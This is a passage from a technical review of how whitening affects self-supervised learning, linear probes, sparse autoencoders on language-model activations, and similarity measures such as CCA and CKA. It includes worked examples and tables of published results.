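"Consistently" is therefore too strong. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which already penalize correlation, did not improve on average under the linear probe. All six drops in linear accuracy occurred with ConvNeXtV2-Pico, for which the paper doesn't average over several random seeds as it does for ResNet-18. The largest effect was on SwAV with ConvNeXtV2-Pico on STL-10, which collapsed and scored 13.8% without whitening but scored 77.7% with it.

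The networks also trained for only 200 passes. BYOL with ResNet-18 scored 65.3% on CIFAR-10 without whitening, while Ermolov and colleagues got 91.7% from BYOL with the same encoder after 1,000 passes. Some of the gains may therefore come from faster training and might shrink with longer runs.

The layer doesn't fully whiten the features, because it uses Iterative Normalization and each batch has only 256 images for 512 features. During evaluation, the layer also whitened each batch separately, so a test image's features depended on the other images in its batch.

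### What decides whether a property stays readable

A network that trains without labels may keep one property of an image and lose another. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which properties remain. For a property with two equally common values, labeled *Y* = +1 and *Y* = −1, the paper defines a quantity *B* that measures how much of the property the features capture. With unlimited data, *B* is the share of the variance in *Y* that the best linear probe explains. Any invertible linear map of the features, including whitening, leaves *B* unchanged.

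Whitening does simplify the probe. For features *z* with mean zero and identity covariance, the expected squared error of a probe with weights *w* and offset *b* is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-w\cdot z-b)^2\big]=1-2\,w\cdot\mathbb{E}[Yz]+\|w\|^2+b^2$$

The minimum is at *b* = 0 and *w* = E[*Yz*], which is half the difference between the average features of the two classes. The least-squares probe therefore points along the mean-difference direction, without the covariance correction that correlated features require. If the class averages are (0.6, 0.3) and (−0.6, −0.3), the weights are (0.6, 0.3) and *B* is their squared length, 0.45. Unequal class sizes would change the length of *w* but not its direction.

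To find out which properties have a high *B*, Luthra and colleagues study an idealized version of the whitening loss, with unlimited data and a network that can compute any function. Every output must have a variance of 1, so properties that vary more across images have no advantage, and the network can lower the loss only by making its outputs correlate more strongly between two views of the same image. They prove that a network with *r* outputs learns the *r* most stable uncorrelated functions, or a rotation of them.

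Suppose smiling, glasses and hair color are uncorrelated in a set of face photographs, and each view of a photograph has randomly shifted colors. The correlation between views is 0.9 for smiling, 0.8 for glasses and, because of the color shifts, only 0.3 for hair color. A network with two outputs keeps smiling and glasses, so a linear probe can't find hair color, even if hair color accounts for more of the variation in the pixels. The properties a probe can find therefore depend on how researchers make the views and how many outputs the network has.

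A softer penalty on the covariance selects the same functions but gives the more stable ones higher variance. With penalty strength γ, a function whose correlation between views is λ has variance 1 + λ/γ. The features contain the same information, but the mean-difference direction generally matches the least-squares probe only after the features are whitened again.

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs labeled with 40 attributes. *B* approached 1 for the most readable attributes but was much lower on average. They also took encoders that others had trained on ImageNet, estimated the most stable functions without labels, and computed *B* from those functions alone. The median difference between this value and the one measured on all the features was below 0.05. Agreement was closer for the networks they trained on CelebA, but this is weaker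 evidence because the selected functions spanned nearly all the available dimensions.

### Better features or easier reading

Nearly all the scores in this section come from simple classifiers trained on frozen features. A higher score may mean the features contain more information about the classes, or only that the same information is easier for the classifier to use.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) shows how the second can happen. It compares two sets of features that span the same space and have the same total variance, but only one set has equal variance in every direction. There is always some task on which a ridge probe is more biased with the unequal features. In the two-unit layer, a moderate ridge penalty of 0.2 per example leaves 50% of the correct weight in the low-variance direction and 90% in the high-variance one. With both variances equal to 1, it leaves 83% in each.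 The paper also proves that an unpenalized probe's weights vary more with the unequal features, though its predictions are the same with both sets.

Equal variances therefore help with some properties and hurt with others. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) make this objection to LeJEPA, a successor to VICReg that pushes embeddings toward a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions. They found that LeJEPA's penalty often fails to detect embeddings that span only three quarters of their dimensions. A stricter penalty raised linear-probe accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 78.9% to 80.0%. Dropping the requirement that an embedding's length be independent of its direction raised it to 81.0%.

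Whitening could improve the features an encoder learns, make them easier for a probe to read, or both. The most direct way to separate these effects is to whiten the frozen features of an encoder trained without whitening and fit the same probe again. Any gain must come from easier reading, because the encoder hasn't changed. If an encoder trained with whitening still scores higher, its features are probably better. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth compared networks that had a whitening layer during both training and evaluation with networks that never had one, so their results combine the two effects. BYOL's gain was twice as large under the nearest-neighbor classifier, which depends directly on distances, as under the linear probe, which suggests that part of the gain comes from easier reading.

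Measures that don't depend on the coordinates are also informative. *B* is one, if researchers estimate it with far more examples than features or check it on held-out data. Rank is another, since no invertible map can change it. When a whitening loss prevents dimensional collapse, the features do span more dimensions, but researchers still need a probe to test whether the extra ones are useful.

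Fine-tuning the whole network tests whether the features are useful when later training can change them. With labels for 1% of ImageNet, a fine-tuned Barlow Twins network reached 55.0% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for a network trained only on those labels, so its advantage isn't limited to frozen features. BYOL reached 53.2% in the same test, although it scored higher than Barlow Twins under a linear probe (74.3% against 73.2%).

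## Sparse autoencoders trained on whitened activations

A linear probe needs labels for the property it reads. To search a frozen network for properties that nobody has labeled, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small, separate network rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has units, because language models seem to represent more concepts than they have units. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction, hoping that the direction stands for a single concept.

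For an activation vector *x*, a basic SAE computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

The columns of *W*_d are the directions, and each entry of *f* is the amount of one direction in the sum. Researchers call a direction together with its amount a feature. ReLU sets negative amounts to zero, and training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most amounts to zero. Top-K SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest amounts for each input.

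### Why correlation and scale matter

Whitening can change an SAE's target because an SAE has to reproduce the activations themselves. It doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalized linear probe (if the optimum is unique) because the labels stay the same. In the two-unit layer with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, an SAE that ignores the weak direction misses 10% of the variance. If we whiten the activations and measure the error on the whitened version, an SAE that ignores the same direction misses 50%.

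Whitening can also change which dictionary has the lowest sparsity penalty. SAEs usually keep their directions at length 1, so the penalty is proportional to the total length of the vectors they add up to reconstruct an activation, and whitening changes those lengths.

Suppose two independent sources are each zero half the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each adds its own direction to the activations. If the two directions have equal length and are 37 degrees apart, the activations have the same 9 to 1 ratio of variances as the two-unit layer. The penalty, which is the total length of the components, averages 1 for a dictionary of the true directions and 0.95 for a dictionary of the two eigenvectors, so training with it favors the eigenvectors. Whitening puts the true directions at right angles. The penalty then averages 1.41 for the true directions and 1.50 for the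 old eigenvectors, so training favors the true directions.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, demonstrated this effect in a simulation. They mixed two sparse sources into 10,000 two-dimensional points, then tried about a million pairs of directions, measuring how sparsely each pair represented the points and how closely it matched the true directions. The sparsest pairs were also the most accurate only after the data was whitened.

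The simulation may overstate the benefit for language models. In the example above, the true directions do better than the eigenvectors even without whitening if the sources are zero more than about 58% of the time. Most SAE features are zero on nearly every input. Whitening also can't put all the true directions at right angles to each other if there are more of them than units, which is the situation SAEs are meant for.

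### Whitening inside the autoencoder

Before training each SAE, Sarawatula and Klindt estimated the mean μ and the PCA whitening matrix *W* from a sample of activations, then kept both fixed. The SAE encodes whitened activations, and its decoder also works in whitened coordinates. They then undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, much as econometricians undo prewhitening after estimating on a filtered time series. With σ for either ReLU or Top-K, this gives

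$$f=\sigma\big(W_eW(x-\mu)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat{x}=\mu+W^{-1}(W_df+b_d)$$

An ordinary SAE could compute the same function, with *W*_e*W* as its encoder and *W*⁻¹*W*_d as its decoder. The reconstruction error is also measured in the original units. Whitening therefore affects the result through the penalty or the Top-K ranking, both of which use whitened lengths, and through the starting weights and the course of training.

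The experiments used the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2B (over 2 billion). The SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 features and were trained on 500 million tokens. The ReLU SAEs used three penalty strengths, and the Top-K SAEs kept 80 or 160 features per token. The paper reports 40 configurations, each trained with and without whitening, but the settings it lists give only 20 configurations (12 ReLU and 8 Top-K), or 40 SAEs in total.

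### Five scores

Sarawatula and Klindt scored the SAEs with a standard set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEBench*. They used five of its measures:

- Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces.
- The cross-entropy score measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's output replaces the original activations, with 1 for no loss and 0 for the result of setting the activations to zero.
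- Single-feature probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a labeled concept, such as a profession, from the one SAE feature that best matches it.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on data where two concepts, such as profession and gender, always occur together, and measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when researchers set the 20 features most related to the unwanted concept to zero.
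- Targeted probe perturbation sets the 20 features most related to one class to zero and measures how much more this hurts the probe for that class than the probes for other classes.

The table shows the averages over both models and all settings.

| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
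| Single-feature probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

All the changes for ReLU were statistically significant. For Top-K, the improvement in probing and the drops in both reconstruction scores were significant, but the changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The cross-entropy score's distance from a perfect 1 more than doubled for ReLU, from 0.020 to 0.046, and more than tripled for Top-K, though Sarawatula and Klindt call the losses in reconstruction minor.

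They report a 372% gain in targeted perturbation for the ReLU SAEs, which is so large mainly because the starting score was close to zero. The gap between the damage to the intended probe and the damage to the others grew from about 2 percentage points to 10. The same increase would have been a 55% gain from the Top-K starting score of 0.141. Even with whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored lower on this test, and on spurious correlation removal, than Top-K SAEs without whitening.

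### Sparsity as a rival explanation

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that ReLU SAEs gain more from whitening because they can spread a concept over a varying number of features, while Top-K SAEs always use the same number. A simpler possibility is that whitening changed how many features were active. The penalty applies to whitened lengths, so a given penalty strength may not produce the same sparsity as it did without whitening. The paper doesn't report how many features the ReLU SAEs used.

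The number of active features per token affects scores on these tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that targeted perturbation favors SAEs with more than 400 active features per token, and that large ReLU SAEs did best on single-feature probing when they had more than 200. They recommend comparing methods at several levels of sparsity. The Top-K SAEs come closer to such a comparison because whitening can't change their limit on active features. For these SAEs, only the probing gain remained.

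*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives another reason to trust the probing result most. Chanin ran the same tests repeatedly on one SAE to estimate how far apart two single scores must be to show a reliable difference. The threshold for single-feature probing was 0.035, and whitening raised that score by about 0.055. The threshold for targeted perturbation with 50 features set to zero was 0.083, slightly more than the rise of 0.078 for ReLU. But that rise is an average over 12 pairs, which reduces the noise, so it is probably a real change in the score.

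It is less certain that a higher score means a better SAE. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial data with known true features. Single-feature probing scores rose with dictionary accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.70. Targeted perturbation scores with 10 features set to zero had a correlation of about zero with accuracy. Spurious correlation removal scores correlated with accuracy at that setting, but a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either of the last two tests to evaluate SAEs.

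Both tests edit SAE features, so neither measures whether whitening makes an ordinary probe rely less on spurious correlations. The study also left out *SAEBench*'s test of whether a language model can describe what activates a feature. The probing result therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that single features match labeled concepts better after whitening.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that the tests using labeled concepts gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, possibly because the smaller model represents the concepts less well. The averages in the table give the two models equal weight.

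### Noisy directions and dead features

Sarawatula and Klindt worry that whitening makes every direction equally important, even those that contain only noise, so the SAE uses some of its limited capacity to represent noise. This could explain the worse reconstruction. They suggest combining whitening with noise removal, or training the SAE directly on the language model's next-token loss.

In Top-K SAEs, the ranking can cause this problem. Suppose a feature along the weak direction of the two-unit layer has a whitened amount of 2, and one along the strong direction has a whitened amount of 1.5. A Top-1 SAE keeps the weak feature, even though in original units it accounts for a squared length of only 0.8, against 4.05 for the strong one.

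The ReLU penalty has the opposite effect. A typical activation has a whitened length of 1 along either direction, so representing it incurs the same penalty in both. But doing so reduces the squared error, measured in the original units, by 1.8 in the strong direction and by 0.2 in the weak one. The benefit per unit of penalty is therefore 9 times larger in the strong direction, compared with 3 times larger without whitening. This means the whitened penalty discourages weak directions more than the ordinary one does, unless the reconstruction error is also measured in whitened units. Noise can still enter through the encoder, since every direction influences the features equally at the start of training.

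The covariance estimates also add some noise. Sarawatula and Klindt used only 20,480 activations for Pythia's 768 units and 32,768 for Gemma's 2,304. If Gemma's activations were independent and normally distributed, sampling error alone would make the variances after whitening range from about 0.6 to 1.9.

Equalizing the variances solves one problem with Top-K SAEs. If a few directions have nearly all the variance, the features aligned with them rank in the top K on every input, and the others never activate. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied these "dead" features in 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. In one layer of the DNA model Evo1, 73% of features were dead before training, even with centered activations. Standardizing each coordinate reduced this to 49%, and PCA whitening reduced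 it to zero.

Simon and colleagues eliminated dead features with only partial whitening. They replaced each eigenvalue λ with λ^(1−α), and an α of about 0.6, which would reduce a variance ratio of 9 to 2.4, was enough. In most models, including GPT-2 and the Pythia models they tested, centering alone removed nearly all dead features. Since whitening includes centering, a comparison with SAEs trained on centered activations would help show how much of the gain in Sarawatula and Klindt's study comes from removing correlations.

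Simon and colleagues prefer the milder treatment where it works, because high-variance directions may contain more of the structure that researchers want to find. They say whitening produces the *SAEBench* gains by weighting reconstruction errors equally. That explanation doesn't fit the procedure that Sarawatula and Klindt describe, which restores the original weighting before computing the error.

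### Tests on larger models

The closest test on a larger model measured only reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Top-K SAEs with 64 active features on four language models, with and without whitening, using three random seeds each. They undid the whitening before measuring errors. In some of these models, extremely large activations at a few tokens cause one direction to have nearly all the variance. Explained variance then mostly measures how well the SAE reproduces that direction, so Delisle and Tan also measured the error outside it.

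| Model | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the main direction | Next-token loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.43% → 0.49% | 13.7% → 13.4% | 4.114 → 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91% → 0.95% | 22.1% → 21.8% | 3.196 → 3.202 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4% → 4.9% | 19.8% → 20.0% | 3.042 → 3.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% → 0.10% | 32.3% → 19.6% | 2.505 → 2.465 |

Whitening raised the total error in all four models, in line with Sarawatula and Klindt's results. In Qwen, however, it greatly reduced the error outside the main direction, and the model predicted text better with the whitened SAE's output. Total error can therefore rise even when reconstruction improves for the part of the activations that varies more from token to token.

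Most of Qwen's improvement probably comes from shrinking one direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the remaining error fell to 20.2%, almost as low as with whitening. The constant their whitening added to every eigenvalue was a ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. In Qwen, this constant is roughly 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so most of them kept their relative variances.

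In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, including Klindt (2026), returned to Gemma-2-2B. They estimated the whitening matrix from 500 million tokens, thousands of times more data than in the earlier study, and used a larger version of the probing test with 113 tasks. Their whitened SAEs, which were similar to Top-K SAEs and had 65,536 features, had a single-feature accuracy of 0.770. An unwhitened SAE of the same size from Google's Gemma Scope collection scored 0.779 with fewer active features. The Gemma Scope SAE had trained on 160 times as many tokens and used a different activation function, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of whitening. It does show that an unwhitened SAE can match the whitened scores on this test.

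## Measuring how similar two networks' representations are

Researchers often want to compare what two networks have learned, for example to find out whether two training runs learned the same features. They can't do this unit by unit. If we train a network twice from different random starting weights, the fifth unit of a layer in one copy generally doesn't correspond to the fifth unit in the other. Layers from different architectures may also have different numbers of units.

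Researchers usually run the same *n* inputs through both networks and record one layer's activations in each. This gives two matrices, *X* and *Y*, with a column for each input and a row for each unit. The researchers then subtract each unit's mean and compute a single score from the two matrices, usually between 0 and 1.

A similarity measure has to give the same score when we reorder the units, and most measures also do so when we rotate the activations. According to a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, researchers disagree about whether the score should also stay the same under any invertible linear map. Some argue that it should, because the next linear layer could undo the map, leaving the network's output unchanged. Whitening is an invertible linear map, so a measure with this property gives the same score before and after whitening.

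### Two formulas

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeatedly finds the next most correlated pair whose sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common similarity score is the average of the squares of the resulting correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.

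Whitening gives all of these correlations at once. With Σ_X and Σ_Y for the two covariance matrices and Σ_XY for the table of covariances between the units of one network and those of the other, they are the singular values of

$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$$

This matrix contains the covariances between the two representations after ZCA whitening of each.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the same covariances without whitening:

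$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_F^2}{\|\Sigma_X\|_F\,\|\Sigma_Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is also the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables of dot products between inputs, the matrix *K* from the section on whitening data. It is high when the two networks agree on which inputs are alike.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, rewrote both scores in terms of principal components, which are the activations along each eigenvector. If λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances of the components in the two networks, *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between component *i* of one and component *j* of the other, and *p* is the number of units in the narrower layer, then

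$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

CCA weights every pair of components equally, while CKA weights each pair by the product of its variances. If we whiten both representations, all the variances become 1, and CKA equals CCA up to a constant factor that depends on the two widths. If the layers also have equal width, the two scores are identical.

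### Two networks that share one direction

Suppose two networks each have a layer like the two-unit layer from the first section, whose components have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Their high-variance components are perfectly correlated across inputs, and their low-variance components are unrelated. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so CCA gives 0.5. CKA gives 1.8² / (1.8² + 0.2²), or 0.99. If the networks instead share only the low-variance component, CCA is still 0.5, but CKA is 0.01.

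The gap between CKA and CCA grows with the number of units. If two layers of 100 units share one direction that carries 90% of each layer's variance, and the rest is spread evenly over 99 directions that are unrelated between the layers, CKA is 0.9999 and CCA is 0.01.

Several measures lie between these extremes. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) applies CCA to only the strongest components, typically enough to account for 99% of the variance, so each component has a weight of either one or zero. Projection-weighted CCA averages all the canonical correlations, weighting each by how much it contributes to the original activations. Linear regression measures how much of the variance in *X* we can predict from *Y*, which amounts to whitening only *Y*.

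Regularized CCA, also known as canonical ridge, adds a constant κ to every variance before whitening, like the regularized ZCA that image researchers use. Kornblith and colleagues derive a normalized version in which each variance λ in the CKA formula becomes λ/(λ + κ). Setting κ to zero gives CCA, and the score approaches CKA as κ grows. With κ = 0.2, the weights in the example are 0.9 and 0.5, the same as for the ridge probe in the section on self-supervised learning.

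Another option, the orthogonal Procrustes method, is to rotate one representation to match the other as closely as possible. Normalized Bures similarity, a score based on this method, sums the singular values of Σ_XY, whereas CKA sums their squares, so strong directions dominate the Bures score less. The table shows how the measures score the two cases in the example.

| Measure | Only the strong direction shared | Only the weak direction shared |
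| --- | --- | --- |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, keeping 80% of the variance | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Regularized CCA, κ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Linear regression | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Normalized Bures similarity | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Kornblith and colleagues didn't recommend regularized CCA for exploratory work, because the researcher has to choose κ, which makes it less clear what "similarity" means. SVCCA has the same problem, as its two rows in the table show.

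### Too many units for the number of inputs

The strongest theoretical objection to CCA is that it can fail to distinguish between representations when there are few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that, like CCA, is unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation that has as many independent dimensions as there are inputs.

To prove this, let *X* and *X*′ be two such representations with *p* units each. If *p* is larger than *n*, add *p* − *n* columns to each matrix to make it square and invertible. Some invertible matrix *A* then turns the first square matrix into the second, so *AX* = *X*′. Multiplying by *A* doesn't change the score, so *X* and *X*′ must have the same score when compared with any third representation.

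For example, suppose three units give linearly independent activation vectors for a cat, a dog and a truck. A linear map can turn these vectors into any other three linearly independent vectors. The measure therefore can't distinguish a network that puts the cat near the dog from one that puts the dog near the truck. Whitening raw inputs loses the same information when the examples don't outnumber the features.

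The problem shrinks only slowly as the number of inputs grows. Two unrelated layers with 1,000 units each have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.5 on 2,000 inputs and 0.1 on 10,000.

Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the scale of a direction is meaningful, because it affects what gradient descent learns first and because networks trained from different random starts had similar large principal components. A measure that ignores scale can't distinguish networks that match in those components from networks that match only in tiny ones.

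### Matching layers across training runs

To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often it was the layer in the same position. They repeated the test with ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, taking activations at four places within each of the 12 sublayers. The table gives the share of correct matches. For the Transformers, it gives the range across the four places.

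| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% | 88–95% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1% | 85–91% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |
| CKA with a distance-based kernel | 99.1% | 89–98% |

The last row replaces the dot product between two inputs with a similarity that falls as their distance grows. In the convolutional networks, CKA almost always picked the right layer out of nine candidates, while CCA did no better than guessing (about 11%). Without the normalizing denominator in its formula, linear CKA matched only 22.2% of the layers.

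The Transformer results are much less favorable to CKA, whose linear version beat mean squared CCA at only one of the four places. Layer width may explain part of the difference between the Transformer and convolutional results. All the Transformer layers had the same width, and Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens. In the convolutional networks, the first layers had 16,384 values per image and later ones had far fewer. The CCA score of two unrelated layers rises with the width of the wider one, so CCA probably favored the widest layers whether or not they matched. The large gap in the first column therefore doesn't show that weighting by variance is better when inputs are plentiful and widths are equal.

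### Changes that CKA barely registers

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether similarity measures detect the loss of information that a linear probe can use. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest, and tracked how well a probe could tell positive from negative movie reviews. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts.

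CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were deleted, by which point probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. The Procrustes distance detected it after about 85% were deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and projection-weighted CCA detected it after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

But projection-weighted CCA had the opposite weakness. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two separately trained BERT models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish the seventh layer of another model from the fourth or tenth layer of the same model.

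Ding and colleagues then ran a broader test. They chose the representation with the best accuracy on a task as a reference and measured how far each of the others was from it. A useful measure should give larger distances to representations with lower accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation between distance and drop in accuracy for several sets of BERT models.

| What differed between representations | Task | Projection-weighted CCA | Procrustes | CKA |
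| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for positive reviews | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe for positive reviews | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs designed to defeat a shortcut | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

CKA did best when the layer varied and worst when weak components were missing. Procrustes always performed close to the best measure, so it is a reasonable default among these three, although none of them did well on the last task.

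Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much a single component matters. If we replace component *k* with noise of the same variance, the scores fall from 1 to about

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{Bures}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

In the two-unit layer, destroying the weak component therefore lowers CKA by only 1%, but lowers normalized Bures similarity by 10%.

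They also adjusted random noise step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the monkeys watched moving colored dots and had to attend to either the color or the motion. CKA came close to 1 while a decoder still couldn't read the relevant cue from the artificial data as well as from the recordings. The angular Procrustes score needed for the artificial data to carry most of the cue also depended on the dataset. A score of 0.5 was enough for one set of recordings, but another required more than 0.8.

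### A few inputs can decide the score

Sometimes the dominant direction comes from a small share of the inputs. Earlier work with CKA had found long blocks of consecutive layers in large image classifiers whose representations appeared almost identical. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to images whose activations were much larger than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in another.

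When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest values on the first principal component, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, leaving out 1% was enough. The high CKA between these layers therefore came from a small group of images, not the dataset as a whole. Language models with extremely large activations at a few tokens, such as the Qwen model in the previous section, could produce the same effect.

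An outlier in only one of the representations can make CKA too low. For example, two identical sets of 10,000 activation vectors, each with 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, have a CKA of 1. Moving one vector in the second set far enough away lowers CKA to about 0.001, because that vector then accounts for nearly all of the set's variance. CCA falls only to about 0.99, because whitening shrinks the one direction that the outlier stretched. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that it is often easy to change CKA a great deal without substantially changing what a network does.

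*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units can make CKA low even when two networks represent the same features. Suppose two networks both represent two uncorrelated features with variance 1. One has 100 identical units for the first feature and one unit for the second, and the other has one unit for the first and 100 for the second. With suitable later weights, both networks can compute the same function. Yet their CKA is only 0.02, and it approaches zero as the number of copies grows. Their CCA is 1 if we ignore directions with no variance.

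*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of outliers by using only the order of distances. Its score is the share of randomly chosen input triples for which both networks agree on which of the last two inputs is closer to the first. Unrelated representations score about 0.5. If 1% of the inputs are outliers, they appear in only about 3% of the triples and can't change the score by more than 0.03. But distances between unwhitened activations still depend mainly on high-variance directions, so the method doesn't give low-variance directions more weight. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can rank all distances identically, which gives an ordinal score of 1, and still have a CKA below 1.

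### Small samples of inputs and of neurons

CKA is also unreliable when units greatly outnumber inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the score then approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data, and recommends a debiased version. For two unrelated layers with *p* uncorrelated units each and *n* inputs, the ordinary score is about *p*/(*n* + *p*), or 0.89 with eight times as many units as inputs.

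This bias can create misleading trends, because larger models have wider layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reexamined a claim that language and vision models represent the world more similarly as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with matching texts, and took each pair's highest score over all pairs of layers. This adds a second bias, because models with more layers have more chances to get a high score by luck.

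To correct for both, they shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, recomputed the highest score many times, and treated a score near the top of the shuffled results as zero. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45. SVCCA also lost its upward trend, so whitening did not protect against the problem. A measure that counts shared nearest neighbors kept a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall geometry.

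Neuroscientists comparing a network with a brain area can record only a small fraction of the area's neurons. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that this makes estimates of both CKA and CCA too low. With few neurons, the estimated principal components become mixtures of the true ones, and this affects the weak components most.

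Recording too few neurons can reverse the ranking of two models. In a simulation with 200 stimuli, one model matched the brain's three strongest components and another matched the next three. Under a version of SVCCA that keeps ten components, the second model was more similar to the full population, but the first scored higher when only 30 neurons were recorded.

Kang and colleagues correct for the bias by assuming that the true variances follow a power law and estimating how much the components have mixed. For two identical simulated populations, the correction brought the score close to the true value of 1 with only about 20 neurons. They also applied the correction to 20 of 103 neurons recorded in V2, a visual area of the monkey brain, and it raised the similarity score for every model they tested. The simulation is better evidence that the correction works, since the true similarity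 between the models and all of V2 is unknown.

### Whether variance indicates importance

More data can reduce these sampling errors, but CCA and CKA would still disagree in the two-unit example with unlimited data. This is because CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, while CCA weights all directions equally. Whether directions with more variance matter more is also a question for diagnostics that measure how much of a representation's variance a probed property explains.

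Some evidence supports CKA's assumption. Kornblith and colleagues found that separately trained networks agreed mainly in their strongest directions. Near the output of the CIFAR-10 networks, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. If a measure gives the many remaining directions equal weight, differences between training runs can hide this agreement. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of methods for making networks forget training data, computed both CKA and SVCCA and found similar patterns across layers. It preferred CKA because separately retrained networks had more clearly similar scores under CKA.

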